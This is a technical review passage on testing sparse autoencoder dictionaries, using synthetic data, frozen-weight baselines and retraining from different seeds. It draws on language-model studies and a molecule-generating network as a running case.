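A tie between the trained and untrained networks' probe scores is harder to interpret than a gap. The trained SynFlowNet generates molecules with high rewards and the untrained one can't, so training must have changed something. The probes couldn't detect the change, partly because some of the trained network's scores, such as those for halogens and size, were already at or very close to 1 and had little or no room to improve. Probes also don't detect changes in the length of a direction, as in the chlorine example, though such changes may strongly affect later layers. Most importantly, RDKit can compute all eleven properties from the finished structure, and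 the network can pass on that structure without training.

A better test would use a property that matters for SynFlowNet's task but is hard to infer from the current molecule. One candidate is the highest drug-likeness a molecule could reach with one more reaction. This depends on which reactions fit the molecule and which building blocks are available, and representing it would help a network pick good reactions. Researchers could estimate it for a sample of the 32,054 molecules by applying the reaction templates, without the lost network, and then compare how well the trained embeddings, the descriptors and the embeddings of 20 untrained networks predict it.

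## Testing whether the dictionary finds the right directions

An untrained network can show what training added to a model's embeddings, but not whether the SAE split those embeddings along the right directions. Researchers can test the dictionary itself in two ways. One is to train an SAE on artificial embeddings built from directions they chose, then count how many of those directions it finds. The other works on real embeddings, whose true directions nobody knows. Researchers fix part of the SAE at random values and measure how much worse it does than a fully trained one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

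### Data built from known directions

Researchers make artificial embeddings from a fixed list of random directions. For each embedding, they choose a few directions, give each a strength, and add them up. The SAE receives only the sums. Korznikov and colleagues built embeddings of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, using about 20 in each embedding. They matched the SAEs' settings to the data and compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

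When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. When some directions were more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. The other three still explained about 70% of the variance.

Random directions would come close to that figure. If we draw 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and pick the 20 closest in direction to a given embedding, their squared cosines with it average about 0.08. The sum of these 20, each weighted by its dot product with the embedding, explains about 60% of the variance after rescaling. With so many directions to choose from, a dictionary can approximate any embedding fairly well without containing the directions that produced it.

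TopK succeeded, so the data must have contained enough information to find the directions. BatchTopK differs only in letting the number of active factors vary between inputs, so a small change in the sparsity rule can turn near-complete success into near-complete failure.

These features were independent of each other, which is unlikely to be true of features in real models. *SynthSAEBench* provides artificial data with more structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 factors, because dictionaries used on language models probably also have fewer factors than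 there are features.

On this data, the best SAE design, Matryoshka, had an average F1 of about 0.88 when each factor was used as a detector for its closest feature. Supervised probes trained on the same embeddings reached 0.974, so the embeddings contained information that the SAEs did not fully isolate.

In the same benchmark, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the embeddings best but recovered the features poorly. These SAEs choose factors one at a time, subtracting each factor's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

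Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. TopK again recovered the directions best, with an average best cosine of 0.83 at k = 100, and Matryoshka did worst, at 0.38. Matryoshka had ranked first in the benchmark's own experiments, but those omitted TopK, used different values of L0, and scored recovery by pairing each factor with a different feature. A ranking of designs may therefore depend as much on the training settings and the scoring method as on the designs.

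### A study with no full recoveries

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested when an SAE recovers features and when it merges pairs in which one feature never occurs without the other. Lionel Levine had specified the experiment as an open problem. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time. Plascencia varied the share of features in such pairs, the L1 penalty and the dictionary size, and trained 20 SAEs from different random starts for each of ten combinations of these settings.

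None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a pair of features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature's best match in the dictionary had a cosine of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Random dictionaries of the same size would give about 0.34. Training for twice as long at one of the better settings raised the typical cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. None of 3,300 further fits with a faster training method recovered all the features either, although a third of those dictionaries had only 128 factors, too few to recover all 256 features.

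Full recovery requires a separate factor with a cosine of at least 0.95 for each of the 256 features, so an SAE that found 255 would fail. But even at the best of the ten settings, an average of only 3.6% of the features had such a match.

The more serious limitation is that the SAEs were hardly sparse. In the dictionaries with 256 factors, a typical input activated between 29% and 48% of them, or about 75 to 123 factors for an embedding of 64 numbers. Sixty-four directions are normally enough to reach any point in that space, so near-perfect reconstruction was easy. The penalties were also weak. Even the largest would reduce a coefficient by only 0.01 if the directions were at right angles, while the true strengths were between 1 and 2. Researchers who checked L0 would probably have rejected these dictionaries, just as A S and colleagues rejected SynFlowNet dictionaries with more than 500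 active factors. Plascencia tested only plain L1 SAEs, so the result is more useful as a caution against relying on reconstruction error than as evidence about newer designs.

### How far artificial data resembles real embeddings

All three artificial datasets satisfy the assumption behind SAEs, because each embedding is a sum of a few fixed directions. *SynthSAEBench* therefore treats such data as a minimum test, arguing that a design that fails it is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the artificial data isn't harder than real embeddings in some other way, such as crowding.

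Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and we read each feature by taking the dot product of the embedding with its true direction. An active feature gives a reading of about 1. An inactive one would give 0, but every active direction adds a small error. If *a* features are active in *n* dimensions, the total error has a standard deviation of about √(*a*/*n*), which is 0.45 for the data with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. Among thousands of inactive features, many will then have readings above 1 by chance. The table gives the expected number of these per input.

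| Data | Dimensions | Features | Active | Inactive features reading above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 40 |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 8 | 0.6 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 0.02 |

In the first dataset, even an encoder that used the true directions this way would find about twice as many false features as real ones. The data in *SynthSAEBench* is more realistic in most respects and far less crowded, although Korznikov and colleagues write that more realistic data would only be harder. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma 2 2B. Nobody knows how many features Gemma has, so we can't say which row Gemma resembles most.

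Success on artificial data may not carry over to real embeddings. Real features might curve through several dimensions, like the ring of seasons in the recipe model, and the artificial data has no such features. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's large lead on artificial data didn't show up on Gemma, where partly random TopK dictionaries scored about as well as a trained one. They conclude that the lead came from the simplified data. This doesn't follow, because their main argument is that the scores used on Gemma don't measure whether an SAE has found the right directions. TopK might have found more of Gemma's features without any effect on those scores.

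Researchers can make artificial data more relevant by matching it to their own embeddings. For SynFlowNet, the data would have 256 dimensions and 32,054 examples, with most of the variance in about half the dimensions. Researchers could then vary the number of features in the data, from fewer than 256 to several thousand, and apply the recipe used for the 1,024-factor dictionary to each dataset. If the recipe failed to find the features even when there were few, there would be little reason to trust the directions it finds in the real embeddings.

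### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real embeddings, Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's performance depends on learning. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 factors on the 2,304-dimensional embeddings from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Alongside the ordinary SAEs, they trained three kinds in which some of the weights could not move freely:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
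- The **soft-frozen decoder** lets each direction move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
- The **frozen encoder** keeps its random rows, so each factor always responds to the same random projection of the embedding. Only the decoder learns.

They compared these with full training on four measures. The first was explained variance, and the second was the accuracy of automatic naming on 200 factors. Half the test passages for naming activated the factor and the rest were random, which makes the test easy, and guessing would score 0.5. The third measure, probing, tested how well one or five factors predicted labels such as a person's profession or a text's language. Guessing would score 0.5 here too.

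The fourth was a causal editing test called RAVEL. To make Gemma say that Paris is in Japan, for instance, the researchers replace some of the factor values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The program learns which values to replace. A good edit changes the country but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris. The score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at preserving the others.

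The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active factors. Dashes mark naming scores that the paper only plots.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Naming | Probing, one factor | Probing, five factors | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
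| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen dictionaries match trained ones in naming, probing and editing. But they use the best frozen dictionary for each measure, and none does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in probing but is much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder edits as well as the trained SAE but loses much of its advantage in probing with five factors. The frozen encoder's factors are hard to name, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7.

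### Whether the frozen dictionaries really match

The paper's own significance tests show that "match" is too strong. They compare full training with five frozen versions (including different kinds of random start) across two SAE designs and three layers, one of them in Llama 3 8B, for 30 comparisons in total. Full training was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. In one comparison the frozen dictionary had failed to train and explained none of the variance, so the counts slightly overstate full training's advantage.

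The lack of significant differences may also be due to the small number of runs. Each comparison used three seeds per dictionary, and single-factor probing scores for the trained SAEs typically had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across seeds. With so few seeds, a gap has to reach about 0.05 to be significant, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that two dictionaries are equally good.

Most of the ties were with the soft-frozen decoder, which full training beat significantly in two of six probing comparisons and none of six editing comparisons. Full training beat the versions with a completely frozen part in 19 of 24 probing comparisons and 20 of 24 editing comparisons.

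Some of the ties in editing are weak evidence about the dictionaries. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the frozen ones scored 0.491 to 0.509. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but fail to change the intended one. The trained dictionary was hardly better than no edit, so there was almost no room for a frozen one to do worse. The results from layer 12 are more informative.

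The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Let r be a factor's random starting direction and f a feature's true direction, at right angles to r and also of length one. The direction

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

has length one and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its cosine with f is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with f, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions reaches only about 0.09. A factor that moves as far as it can towards f therefore ends up much closer to it than any random direction would be.

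Several factors together can come closer to f than one factor alone. If ten factors each move towards f in this way and are active together, their different random parts largely cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with f.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within reach of any soft-frozen factor is less than one in 10³¹⁵. This is correct if "within reach" means that the factor could point exactly along that direction, but a factor that can't do so may still learn about it. In another experiment, they tightened the limit. The second column in the table shows the highest cosine that a factor can then have with a true direction at right angles to its starting point.

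| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with f | Explained variance | Probing, one factor | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Even the strictest limit allows a cosine more than three times as high as the best random one. Editing results get worse as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, which would be expected if these movements were useful. Probing results hardly change, perhaps because they depend only on when a factor is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder is trained without this limit.

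The experiment shows that high naming and editing scores don't prove that a dictionary's directions are correct. A soft-frozen factor can reach a cosine of at most about 0.67 with a typical feature, yet at layer 12 soft-frozen dictionaries edited as well as fully trained ones and scored only slightly lower on naming. This result doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing beyond random directions.

The researchers also found that after 5% of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, even though most of its directions had moved little. By the end of training, it explained 86%. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly reports that when computation is limited, reconstruction can look finished while directions from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

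### Responses and further tests

When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first appeared in February 2026, its abstract concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The discussion in the November revision is more modest, describing the findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the evidence supports this version better.

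The closest thing to a published reply is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits the same scores and which Chanin describes as complementary to the frozen baselines. Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, so that each factor was active on the same inputs as before but added the wrong direction. Chanin also built a dictionary with entirely random weights and the same L0.

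| Dictionary | Probing, five factors | Naming | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no effect on probing or naming because neither uses the decoder, so these two scores can't test a dictionary's directions. They can test its encoder. A dictionary with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, which helps explain why such dictionaries do well on both scores. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for probing and naming. It scored lowest on single-factor probing, and few of its factors were easy to name.

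The random dictionary did clearly worse than the trained one on all three measures. But a reader who didn't know what a random dictionary scores could easily mistake a probing score of 0.744 for modest success.

Chanin also used artificial data to check whether the scores rise when a dictionary recovers more of the true directions. Probing accuracy generally did, but it levelled off too early to distinguish among good dictionaries. With 16 factors, it was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another common score, which measures how well deleting factors removes an unwanted association from a probe, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

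A factor can match a true direction almost exactly and still have no causal effect. In an experiment with known directions, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that up to 77% of the features apparently recovered by a poor SAE had no causal effect. In an excellent SAE the figure was 9%, and some of the ineffective features had cosines of almost exactly 1 with the true directions.

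Other researchers have since compared trained dictionaries with random ones, with mixed results. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which concerns language models that predict the outcomes of clinical trials, individual factors in the trained dictionary detected 58 of the expert-labelled attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for a random dictionary of the same size and 5 for the model's neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used factors to match related items, such as formal mathematical statements. The paper specified in advance that the trained dictionary had to win at least 12 of 16 comparisons with a random one, and the trained dictionary won 16 of the 17 eventually run.

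*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a method that uses an SAE to detect whether a model has been fine-tuned. The method worked just as well with a random dictionary (z-score of −16.4) as with the trained SAE (−15.9), though the researchers tried only one random dictionary.

Random projections roughly preserve the distances between embeddings, which is probably why they can be enough to detect an overall change in the embeddings. Detecting a particular clinical attribute requires a factor that responds to that attribute and little else, and random directions seldom provide one.

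The choice of score also matters for images. When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, their matching score fell clearly, but two common measures of whether each factor has a single meaning hardly changed.

### Running a frozen baseline

To run this test on another model, researchers train the three frozen versions on the same embeddings as the real dictionary, with the same size, sparsity and number of passes. Korznikov and colleagues recommend drawing the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the embeddings. For the other two versions, they recommend drawing the starting weights evenly from all directions. Matching the covariance matters for SynFlowNet, whose embeddings vary mostly within about half of their 256 dimensions. Directions drawn evenly would point largely into the half with little variation,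 and the frozen decoder would fail for that reason alone.

One way to enforce the soft limit is to check each direction after every update. If its cosine with its starting direction r has fallen below 0.8, the program replaces it with 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is the component of the updated direction perpendicular to r, scaled to unit length.

Resampling also needs to change in the frozen versions, because it would otherwise put directions computed from the data into a dictionary that is supposed to be random. When a factor is replaced, its frozen part should get new random values.

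The score has to depend on the part of the SAE being tested. Researchers can check this quickly by shuffling the trained dictionary's directions and recomputing the score. If it doesn't change, the score measures only the encoder, and the frozen encoder is the right baseline. Reconstruction and editing depend on the directions, so the frozen decoder is the right baseline for them. The editing test can't be run on SynFlowNet because its checkpoint is lost. Reconstruction can still be tested, but researchers should compare the errors directly rather than the variance explained. The trained dictionary explains 99.85% of the variance, so a frozen one that explained 95% would have 33 times the error.

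There is no agreed margin for success, and Korznikov and colleagues advise against a single pass mark. The gap should at least exceed the variation between seeds. With five seeds for each version, a difference between the averages is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.5 times the standard deviation between seeds, or about 0.045 for a probing score with a standard deviation of 0.03.

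A gap can be significant and still be small, so it helps to express it as a share of what the trained dictionary achieves beyond chance:

share = (trained − frozen) / (trained − chance)

For probing with one factor on Gemma, this gives 13% for the frozen decoder and 38% for the frozen encoder. Even at 38%, random encoder rows account for more than half of what the best single factor seems to achieve. If an SAE's advantage is that small, its probing score is weak evidence for any particular factor.

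For individual factors, researchers can repeat the search that found them. For SynFlowNet, they would look for chlorine, bromine, iodine, fluorine and boron factors in every version and seed, choosing each factor on one set of molecules and testing it on another. A random encoder row is unlikely to align with the chlorine direction unless chlorine accounts for much of the variation between embeddings. If the trained dictionaries nearly always have a precise chlorine factor and the frozen encoders almost never do, the SAE must have learned to separate chlorine from the rest of the embedding. If the frozen encoders have one as often, the detector can't be attributed to what the trained dictionary learned.

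## Retraining the dictionary to see which factors return

A factor can do better than a random one and still depend on the random numbers that training started from, as "spring" did in the recipe example. To test whether a real factor is definite, researchers retrain the SAE from a different seed and measure stability, the extent to which the same factors return in the new dictionary.

### Matching two dictionaries

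Only the seed should change between runs. The embeddings, their order, the dictionary size and the sparsity stay the same.

The order of factors in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers match factors across runs by comparing their directions. The simplest method pairs each factor in one dictionary with the factor in the other that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The alternative is to use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs factors one-to-one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The methods can disagree when a dictionary contains near-duplicates. If two factors both resemble the same factor in the other run, the first method counts both as found, while the second has to give one of them a worse match. This seldom matters in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of factors matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%.

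A cosine between two runs means little without knowing what random directions would give. In SynFlowNet's 256 dimensions, the cosine between a given direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or 0.0625. The largest of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best match among 1,024 random directions should have a cosine of about

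3.25 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.20

Cosines of 0.5 and 0.7 are 8 and 11 standard deviations from zero, so a random dictionary of this size will almost never produce a cosine that high.

### SynFlowNet's five dictionaries

A S and colleagues compared the 1,024-factor dictionaries from their five seeds. The mean best match was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only 2.7% of the factors (about 28) had a match above 0.5, and 1% (about 10) had one above 0.7.

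The random figure is slightly higher than the 0.20 calculated above, probably because the program ignored the sign of the cosine. Ignoring the sign gives each random direction two chances to match, which raises the expected maximum to 3.44 standard deviations, or 0.215. If the program did this, it also counted factors that point in opposite directions as matches, even though such factors mean different things when their coefficients are nonnegative.

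The few good matches account for about half of the small gap between 0.237 and 0.214, so the remaining 97% of the factors must average around 0.225, hardly above chance. A S and colleagues conclude that claims about individual factors should be limited to the small core that returns. They present the halogen and boron detectors as findings from individual runs and don't claim that these belong to the core.

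### Language models do better, but not perfectly

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 factors on the output of one component of Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the encoder rows and the decoder directions separately, and counted a factor as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same factor at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this strict standard, two runs shared 42% of their factors. For a dictionary of 131,072 factors trained on Llama 3.1 8B, they shared 30%.

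They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the factors in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some factors may remain unmatched however many dictionaries one trains.

Some factors without partners were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with an accuracy of 0.865. The factor assigned to it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to word fragments. On average, though, factors that appeared in more seeds were easier to interpret.

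Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that all the public Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed. Similarities between them, for example across layers, may therefore come partly from the shared seed.

In a much larger test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 factors and k = 64 on layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained each of its factors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average factor reappeared in about 75% of them. This matching standard is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries were half the size, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

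About 52% of the factors were stable, defined here as reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable factors tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones tended to respond to phrases and grammatical constructions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable factors and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones.

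To compare how much stable and unstable factors matter, the team set factors from each group to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions became. Unstable factors are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so the team removed four of them for every stable one. This more than made up for the difference in frequency, yet removing the stable factors still did far more damage. Part of the reason may be that stable factors are more often very strong when active, which the team did not correct for. Even so, a GPT-2 dictionary without its unstable factors would keep most of its ability to reconstruct embeddings and preserve the model's predictions.

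### A plane can return without its axes

Unstable factors could be noise, or they could be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose the embeddings lie on a plane in a high-dimensional space, spread evenly in every direction around a central point. One dictionary has three vectors pointing from the centre at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every embedding lies along one of a dictionary's vectors or between two neighbouring ones, so either dictionary can reconstruct it exactly with at most two nonnegative coefficients.

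The closest arrows in the two drawings are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so no pair counts as a match at the 0.7 threshold. A dot at 0 degrees needs one arrow in the first drawing and two in the second, and the reverse is true for a dot at 60 degrees. Neither drawing is better over the whole sheet, so the random start determines which one training finds. The arrows in both drawings still span the same sheet. If the dots instead lay in three narrow streaks, one drawing would fit better than the other, and training would tend to find it from any seed.

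Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data. In 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in general positions and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the factors in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The unstable factors from one run occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and largely the same dimensions as the unstable factors from other runs. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary also recognised them in others, with an F1 of about 0.7, whereas calling every factor unstable would score about 0.2. However, the effective size of this shared region is around 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so it is much larger than a single plane and may contain many small planes along with some noise.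 They acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable factor arises in this way.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. Suppose there are three features a, b and c in three dimensions, with two active at a time and their strengths varying freely. Embeddings that contain a and b fill part of one plane, and those that contain a and c fill part of another. The two planes cross in a line, which gives the direction of a. The directions of b and c can be found in the same way, and no other three directions could describe all the data using two at a time.

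*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves uniqueness for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. If the coefficients are random and sparse, the number of samples needed grows no faster than n log n, where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 256 that is about 1,400 times an unknown constant, so SynFlowNet's 32,054 molecules might well be enough for a dictionary of 256 factors.

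SAEs usually have more factors than dimensions. Results for this case include those of Hillar and Sommer (2011) in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*. According to the summary by Peng and colleagues in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the dictionary is unique among those with the same size and number of active factors if the features occur in rich enough combinations. Peng and colleagues also prove a broader version, showing that under their conditions no exact dictionary can use fewer active factors per input, and any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs.

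Real embeddings may break these conditions in several ways:

- **The sums may not be exact.** An SAE always leaves some error, and a model may store some information in a form that isn't sparse at all.
- **The directions may not be independent enough.** If two different sets of K factors gave the same embedding, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of up to 2K directions that adds up to zero. The proofs exclude this by requiring any 2K directions to be independent. Three arrows on one sheet of paper already fail when K is 2.
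- **Too few combinations may occur.** Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem needs data for every possible set of K features. There are more than 10¹⁰² ways to choose 64 factors from 1,024, so no dataset could contain them all.
- **Training may not find the best dictionary.** The theorems describe exact solutions, but training can settle on different imperfect ones, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain their results.

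*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes weaker assumptions. It requires independence only for sets of factors that occur together in the data, and it allows a small error, in which case two SAEs must have nearly the same factors. But each factor must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share. Chemical data violate this condition too, because any two molecules that share chlorine also share a halogen.

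Such hierarchies can make the matching miss a factor that has returned. Let h be a direction for halogens and c one for chlorine, of equal length and at right angles. A chlorinated molecule then has the embedding h + c, which equals 3h + (c − 2h). A dictionary can therefore use c − 2h in place of c, with two active factors either way. The replacement is active on exactly the same molecules as c, but its cosine with c is only 0.45, so it would fail the stability test. Peng and colleagues use this kind of identity to show that, with hierarchies, the directions may not be unique even when the pattern of activity is. SynFlowNet's chlorine detector could therefore return with every seed without its direction ever matching. To check for this, researchers should also compare the molecules on which factors are active.

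Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still activate different factors. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). An SAE using two of these factors can rebuild the embedding (1.4, 1.4) from the first pair, each at strength 1.4, or from the second pair, each at strength 1. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both SAEs have equally small errors.

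### Why SynFlowNet's factors might be less stable

SynFlowNet's dictionaries are much less stable than those for language models, and nobody has tested why. One likely cause is the small training set of about 28,800 molecules, each used 50 times. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of factors that matched by Paulo and Belrose's strict standard.

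| Training tokens | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

When trained on 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE reconstructed the embeddings only slightly worse than the full one, but the two shared almost no factors. SynFlowNet's dictionary also has a low error and few shared factors. It was trained on less than a hundredth as many distinct vectors, although it also has far fewer factors.

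The match rates in this experiment may be too high, because the two SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from data and how much from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each vector only once, but it is hard to see how both could be true.

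Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds, so training time could matter for SynFlowNet too. Its 50 passes in batches of 512 amount to about 2,800 updates, whereas 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048 give about 244,000.

Another possible cause is the number of active factors. SynFlowNet's dictionary uses 64 at a time in 256 dimensions, or one for every four dimensions, while the GPT-2 dictionaries use 64 in 768, or one for every twelve. Paulo and Belrose found that raising this number made TopK dictionaries less stable, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. The uniqueness proofs also suggest a problem, since they would apply only if every set of 128 of SynFlowNet's directions were linearly independent. That takes at least 128 dimensions, and 128 dimensions contain 99.74% of the variance in these embeddings. If the true features lay within those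 dimensions, they would span at most 128, the minimum that independence requires.

Random directions confined to 128 dimensions would have a mean best-match cosine of about 0.30, ignoring signs, which is higher than the trained dictionaries' 0.237. SynFlowNet's factors therefore probably extend well into dimensions where the embeddings hardly vary. The reconstruction error barely constrains individual factors there, as long as their unwanted parts nearly cancel when the active factors are added up. Two factors could then agree in the dimensions where the embeddings do vary and still have a low cosine overall. Projecting the directions onto the embeddings' main axes before matching would show whether this is happening, but the chance level would have to be recalculated for the smaller space.

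Researchers can test all of these explanations because the embeddings still exist. They could train for ten times as long, lower k while keeping the resampling, or train on half the molecules to see whether stability falls. Pooling alone probably isn't the cause, because Peng and colleagues also used one vector for each whole text and found many factors that returned. However, they had 90 million texts and embeddings of at least 3,072 dimensions.

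### Making dictionaries more stable

The choice of sparsity rule has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2:

| Rule | Active factors | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

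The L1 penalty gave the most stable factors but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU reconstructed as well as TopK with k = 80 and had a third as many unstable factors, but it used more factors per token. BatchTopK, which A S and colleagues used for SynFlowNet, was almost identical to TopK. Training on more tokens lowered the unstable share, but in the main TopK setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

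Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs for image models in 2025 and found that they made dictionaries more stable. These SAEs build each direction as a weighted average of real embeddings, which prevents directions from drifting into regions without data. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text but could not get competitive reconstruction. Archetypal SAEs might suit SynFlowNet if its factors do extend into nearly empty dimensions.

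Pooling factors from several runs avoids most of the loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the factors from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable factors. Its average naming score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the accuracy of probes using its single best factor rose from 0.656 to 0.673. But its scores fell on two tests of whether removing factors has a targeted effect, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. Some factors also drifted towards less stable directions during the brief training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Pooling needs many stable factors, and SynFlowNet's five dictionaries each have only about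 ten factors above 0.7.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the SAE itself. They let coefficients be negative, so that one factor can replace a pair of opposite factors. They penalized overlap between factors that are likely to be active together. They also gave the encoder five rounds of calculation instead of one, so that later rounds can correct the first estimate. The table shows the effect on Pythia-160M of adding each change in turn. The last column is the number of factors active in both of two runs, divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

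| SAE | Error | Cosine of matched directions | Shared activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With longer encoder too | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

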